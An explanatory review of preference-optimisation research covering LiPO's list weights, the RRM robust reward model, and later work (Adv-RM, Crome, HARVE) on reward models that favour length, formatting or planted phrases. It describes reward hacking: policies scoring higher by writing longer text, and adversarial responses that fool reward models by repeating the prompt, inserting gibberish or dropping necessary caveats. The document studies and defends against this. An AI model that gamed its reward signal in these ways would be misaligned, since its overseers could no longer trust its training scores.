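Two groups have compared LiPO's weights with equal weights on lists of eight. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B on general instructions and measured win rates against the SFT policy using four judging set-ups. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, trained two Qwen1.5 models on Anthropic's dialogue data and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the dataset's chosen ones. Both groups also trained DPO on a single pair per prompt, so readers can separate the benefit of more pairs from that of the weights.

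| Model and measure | One pair | All pairs, equal weights | All pairs, LiPO's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B, average of four win rates | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-7B, average of four win rates | 67.4% | 78.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, GPT-4 win rate | 28.3% | 33.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, GPT-4 win rate | 47.6% | 56.2% | 63.0% |

In every row, moving from one pair to all pairs helped more than adding the weights. The weights made a clear difference only for Qwen1.5-1.8B. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, the gain of 1.7 points is well within the reported margin of ±4.3 for LiPO. On Mistral-7B, about three-quarters of the lead comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. The judges disagreed on both models that Zhao, Wang and Yin trained, with two reward models slightly favouring equal weights and GPT-4 favouring LiPO's.

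Most of the benefit may not require a full ranking. Mistral-7B averaged 79.2% when trained on only the seven pairs that set the best response against each of the others, and 78.3% when trained on all 28 pairs. Zhao, Wang and Yin concluded that variety among rejected responses matters more than variety among chosen ones.

Both groups were proposing their own methods, which directly optimise smooth approximations of the search-quality measure, so they had no incentive to favour LiPO. Their methods beat it by 0.1 points on Mistral-7B in the first paper and by six points on Qwen1.5-1.8B in the second.

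More recently, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, applied the LambdaLoss formula to translation gaps in preference data. For a Korean prompt, for example, their list contains a chosen and a rejected response in Korean and the same two in English. They rank the chosen Korean response first, then the chosen English, the rejected Korean and the rejected English, so that the policy learns to answer well and in the right language. This beat DPO on same-language pairs in every case across three models and five languages. For Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate against the SFT policy rose from 65.0% to 68.5% in Korean and from 46.2% to 61.8% in Swahili. The main experiments don't include a version with equal weights, and they use a variant of the weights based on the distance between two positions, so the results are better evidence for ranking the four responses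 than for LiPO's particular formula.

### Labels, cost and fresh responses

LiPO-λ relies on the reward model more than DPO does when both train on the same lists, because it uses the model's confidence as well as its choices. That should help when higher confidence reflects a larger difference in quality. But when the reward model is confident and ranks a pair in the wrong order, LiPO-λ gives that pair a large weight.

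Labelling also takes many more comparisons as lists grow. Eight responses require 28, 16 require 120 and 32 require 496. Liu and colleagues noted that these comparisons are made only once, before training, and suggested estimating the labels from a subset of them. In search, Qin and colleagues had already reduced the number by comparing neighbouring passages and swapping any in the wrong order, as in a bubble sort. Ten passes through a list of 100 scored 70.5 on the 2020 benchmark, almost the same as comparing all pairs. However, sorting gives only an order, and LiPO-λ also needs the distances between responses.

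LiPO samples its lists before training, so its responses, like RSO's, become out of date as the policy changes. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which Qin coauthored, combined list losses with three rounds of fresh sampling. On AlpacaEval 2, with the correction for length, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters won 41.4% of comparisons after pairwise training and 49.8% with the Plackett–Luce loss. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters won 36.4% after pairwise training, 38.0% with Plackett–Luce, and 40.3% with a loss the paper calls LambdaRank, which it defines without λ weights as the sum of the DPO loss over all pairs. Lists therefore remained useful when the responses were fresh, but the best loss for the Gemma model was Plackett–Luce, which had no advantage over DPO in LiPO's experiments.

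## Why do reward models favour length and formatting, and can training prevent it?

RSO and LiPO-λ both rely on a reward model to choose or label their training pairs, so its mistakes carry over to the policy. With RRM (robust reward model), Liu and colleagues tried to stop the reward model from favouring artifacts, which are features of a response that don't depend on the prompt, such as its length, bold type, emojis or a stock opening phrase.

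### How a reward model can ignore the prompt

In ordinary preference data, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so relevance rarely distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. A reward model can therefore often predict which was chosen without using the prompt. If 80% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones, picking the longer response would predict 80% of the labels. Liu and colleagues used a public mixture of 700,000 pairs from eight sources, in which about 60% of the chosen responses were longer. If a reward model learns to favour length, a policy trained against it can raise its score by writing more.

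The paper sets out the problem as a causal graph, which reflects Liu's background in causal inference. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal S, which measures how much better one response answers the prompt. The two responses alone determine the artifact A, such as the difference in their lengths. S influences the preference label C. The key question is whether A also influences C, which the graph would show as an arrow from A to C.

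Ordinary pairs can't always separate the effect of S from that of A. Suppose the two are perfectly correlated, so that the better response is always longer by a matching amount. A model that predicts the labels from S then fits the data as well as one that uses A or a mixture of the two. Real correlations are weaker, but more data of the same kind may still not help. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features. They showed that DPO makes these policies rely on artifacts, even with unlimited data, if the artifacts either predict the winner directly or are correlated with real quality. Annotators may also prefer longer responses for their length, in which case A does affect the labels. Liu and colleagues want the reward model to ignore artifacts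 even then.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM adds pairs that a model can't label correctly without reading the prompt. For each prompt, it borrows the chosen and rejected responses from two other examples picked at random. Together with the prompt's own two responses, this makes six responses and 15 possible pairs. One of these is the original pair, and simple rules label the other 14:

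- Eight pairs contain one on-topic and one off-topic response. The on-topic response wins, even if annotators rejected it in the original pair.
- Six pairs contain two off-topic responses. They count as ties, so the reward model should give each response a 50% chance.

Length doesn't predict the winner in the eight mixed pairs, because their winners and losers come from the same pool of responses. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs, it wins only about 51% of the original and mixed pairs combined.

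Many of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, had it score a random half of the new pairs, and kept those on which its probability was off by at least 0.2. They kept a mixed pair if the model gave the on-topic response at most an 80% chance of being preferred, and a tie if it gave either response at least a 70% chance. About 1.7 million pairs passed, roughly a third of those scored, which brought the training set to 2.4 million. In this final set the chosen responses are shorter on average than the rejected ones, probably because the filter keeps pairs in which the first model scored a long off-topic response too highly.

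### RewardBench

RewardBench is a public test of reward models. Each item has a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and a model's score is the percentage of items on which it picks the better one. Liu and colleagues trained both their reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
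| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

The largest gain is on Chat Hard, where the ordinary model did little better than chance. Some of the pairs in Chat Hard look much like RRM's mixed pairs, because the worse response answers a related but different prompt. *HARVE* (Shuang Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by another group, labels many of the pairs it takes from Chat Hard "off-topic". The gain is therefore good evidence that RRM's scores depend on whether a response answers the question, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on length.

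Two later papers retrained RRM as a baseline for their own methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary training for six reward models, and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did so for two. In these eight comparisons and the two in the RRM paper, Chat Hard scores always improved, by between 2 and 14 points, and the average never fell. Reasoning scores fell in both of the RRM paper's comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, but the scores rose in seven of the eight later comparisons, which makes the effect on reasoning harder to interpret.

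### Policies trained with RRM

Liu and colleagues tested whether a better reward model produces a better policy. They generated five responses to each prompt with Gemma-2-9b-it, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Gemma on those pairs with DPO. They also tested best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training of the policy.

Liu and colleagues compared RRM with ODIN, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues that deals only with length. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training reduces the correlation between the quality score and length, and the policy then learns only from the quality score.

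On AlpacaEval 2, a language-model judge compares each policy's responses with GPT-4's. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate to offset the judge's bias towards long responses. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, then estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

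| Reward model and policy | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN, DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 | 8.44 |
| Ordinary, best of 64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 | – |
| RRM, best of 64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 | – |

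The 19-point gain in the length-controlled win rate after DPO overstates how much the responses improved. The plain win rate rose by only two points, and most of the rest comes from the RRM policy's responses being 29% shorter. Still, winning slightly more often with much shorter responses is a real improvement, since the judge probably favours long ones. The ODIN policy's responses were even shorter, but it had a lower plain win rate than the ordinary model's policy. On MT-Bench, ODIN was marginally ahead of RRM, so correcting only for length achieved much of the same benefit.

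Removing the ties made almost no difference, so the mixed pairs seem to account for nearly all of the improvement. Without the ties, the length-controlled win rate fell by less than a point and the MT-Bench score went up, but the paper gives no margins of error for either.

RewardBench accuracy is a poor measure of these effects. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, RRM raised the RewardBench average only from 71.01 to 72.25, but raised the length-controlled win rate of best-of-64 sampling from 47.32% to 60.42%.

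### Planted phrases and emojis

Length is related to quality, so Liu and colleagues also planted artifacts unrelated to quality. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, and trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on this data. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma, added the phrase to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them, and counted how often each reward model picked a response containing it. A model that ignores the phrase should pick responses containing it about as often as they occur. The RRM picked them less often than the ordinary model did. A second experiment, which planted bold type and an emoji in the training data and tested the emoji, had the same outcome.

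In the original pairs, only chosen responses contain the phrase, so a response that has it always wins. In the mixed pairs, some of the rejected responses are borrowed ones that contain it. Before filtering, when exactly one response in an original or mixed pair has the phrase, that response wins only 56% of the time. RRM's data therefore make the phrase a much weaker clue, though still a slightly useful one.

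### Is the influence of artifacts gone?

The RRM paper claims more than these results support. Its Proposition 3.2 states that a reward model trained on the original and new pairs has no arrow from A to C. According to the proof, such an arrow would contradict how the new pairs were built, because their labels don't depend on the artifact. But the training data still includes the original pairs, and the new ones give no information about how to choose between two on-topic responses.

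A reward can fit all 14 kinds of new pair nearly perfectly and still favour length. For example, a reward could give off-topic responses 0 points and on-topic responses 10 points plus one for every 100 words. Two off-topic responses would tie, as they should, and an on-topic response would beat an off-topic one almost every time. But when both responses are on topic, one with 300 words would have a 73% chance of beating one with 200, and these are the only comparisons that matter when a policy is learning to answer a prompt.

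A network can learn such a rule only by treating length differently depending on relevance. A reward that was just a weighted sum of relevance, quality and length couldn't do this, and the ties between off-topic responses would push its weight on length towards zero. That is why the mathematical guarantees for ties hold for log-linear policies and don't carry over automatically to neural networks. Neural networks may still behave somewhat like the simpler model, and the shorter responses in the table suggest that RRM weakened the preference for length considerably, though some of it may have survived. When the 2-billion-parameter RRM picked from 64 responses instead of eight, the average length of its picks rose from 1,749 characters to 1,870, although the longer ones may also have been better.

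Ties between two good answers to the same prompt would close the gap more directly. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build them by changing only the artifact in a chosen response and labelling the two versions equal. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the safe response usually had more emojis, then tested it on pairs in which the safe response usually had fewer. Accuracy was 59.3% after adding 500 randomly selected ties and 68.4% after adding the 500 ties on which the model most strongly preferred one version. The model learns nothing from a tie if it already rates the two versions equally, which also supports RRM's practice of discarding pairs that the first model gets right. However, building ties requires knowing which artifact to change, a requirement RRM was designed to avoid.

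Removing the influence of length completely wouldn't be desirable, because some prompts call for a long answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that two earlier length corrections often reduced accuracy on pairs where the longer response was better.

### Safe and unsafe responses

Some qualities, such as safety, matter whatever the prompt is. RRM's rules treat two off-topic responses as equal even if one is harmless and the other dangerous. They also let an unsafe on-topic response beat an off-topic one. Liu and colleagues warned about both problems in an appendix, and suggested using a safety model to remove pairs with an unsafe winner or having an AI check the labels against written rules.

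The evidence on whether this does harm is mixed. Safety accuracy rose by five points in Liu's main experiment. In six comparisons by Srivastava and colleagues, the change ranged from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 5.6. Lu and colleagues, using 70,000 pairs from the same collection as Liu's, found that safety accuracy fell from 89.73 to 80.95 with a 9-billion-parameter model and from 83.24 to 68.92 with a smaller one.

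Part of that drop may come from how Lu and colleagues adapted the method. Their reward model scores one response at a time, and they handled ties by penalising the squared difference between the two scores. The gradient of this penalty keeps growing with the difference, whereas that of the usual loss for ties levels off. If the reward model has learned to score a safe response far above an unsafe one, the squared penalty therefore pushes especially strongly towards closing that gap.

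### Reward models since RRM

Off-topic responses are easy to recognise, and a policy in training will rarely write them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary reward model on 128 prompts and found that a response borrowed from another prompt never fooled it. Their method, Adv-RM, searches for responses that do, using reinforcement learning to train a second policy to write text that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores poorly. According to human judges, these attacks succeeded 79% to 100% of the time against three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

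Adv-RM then adds about 1,000 such responses to the training data as rejected examples. Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues called RRM "quite a strong baseline" but found training with Adv-RM much more stable. Adv-RM takes about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF, and it can be combined with RRM. The improvement was again barely visible in the average RewardBench score, which was 83.99 for Adv-RM and 83.29 for ordinary training.

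Crome, proposed by Srivastava and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses comparisons between on-topic responses, which RRM does not. A large language model lists the qualities that should decide a preference, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites responses to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also uses ties much like RRM's, in which both responses were written for a different prompt. With Gemma-2-9B and a pairwise reward model, the average RewardBench score was 81.22 for ordinary training, 82.54 for RRM and 87.84 for Crome, and Crome's safety score was 12 points above RRM's. Some of this advantage depends on the rewriting model, as Crome's average was 85.15 when a smaller open model replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash.

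Srivastava and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the responses that different reward models selected from 32 samples. Crome's selections beat RRM's by 45.5% to 22.0%, with the rest tied, and beat the ordinary model's by 44.8% to 21.9%. The near-identical margins suggest that RRM's selections were no better than the ordinary model's here, unlike in Liu's AlpacaEval results. A judge biased towards longer responses could explain some of the discrepancy, since these comparisons did not correct for length.

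They also tried several kinds of tie. Ties between off-topic responses gave the best RewardBench average. But ties between two answers to the same prompt, with matching content and different style, gave the best results on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's choices stay the same after changes such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text. This fits the argument that off-topic ties don't fully control what happens among on-topic responses.

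Correcting for length alone can fail on unfamiliar prompts. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset and optimised policies on prompts from another. They measured true quality with a larger "gold" reward model trained on data from the second source. With ODIN, which corrects only for length, the gold score fell during PPO training while ODIN's own score rose. The gold score kept rising when they added a second output to the reward model and trained it to predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They did not test RRM, so it is unknown how it would perform under this kind of shift.

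Many of the remaining weaknesses have little to do with length or formatting. *HARVE* introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 hacking patterns, including fake legal authority, missing reasoning steps and the removal of necessary caveats. In the pairs from law, policy and compliance, good and flawed responses have almost the same average length. Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but accuracy was much lower on some patterns. One model with 3 billion parameters was right on every pair in one reasoning category but on only 21% of those in which the flawed response had lost its caveats. RRM was not among the models tested, but its new pairs don't directly train a model on such cases, because in these cases both responses are on topic.

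HARVE's remedy requires no retraining. Many reward models compute the score as w · h, where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response and w is a fixed list of weights. For each of the three or four patterns on which the model does worst, HARVE takes pairs the model ranked incorrectly and averages the difference between the representations of the flawed and good responses. It then subtracts from w the part that points in the directions of these averages. Accuracy on the targeted patterns rose by an average of 21.1 points, compared with about seven points for the better of two fine-tuning baselines. On the other patterns, accuracy rose for five of the eight models and fell by less than two points for the other three.
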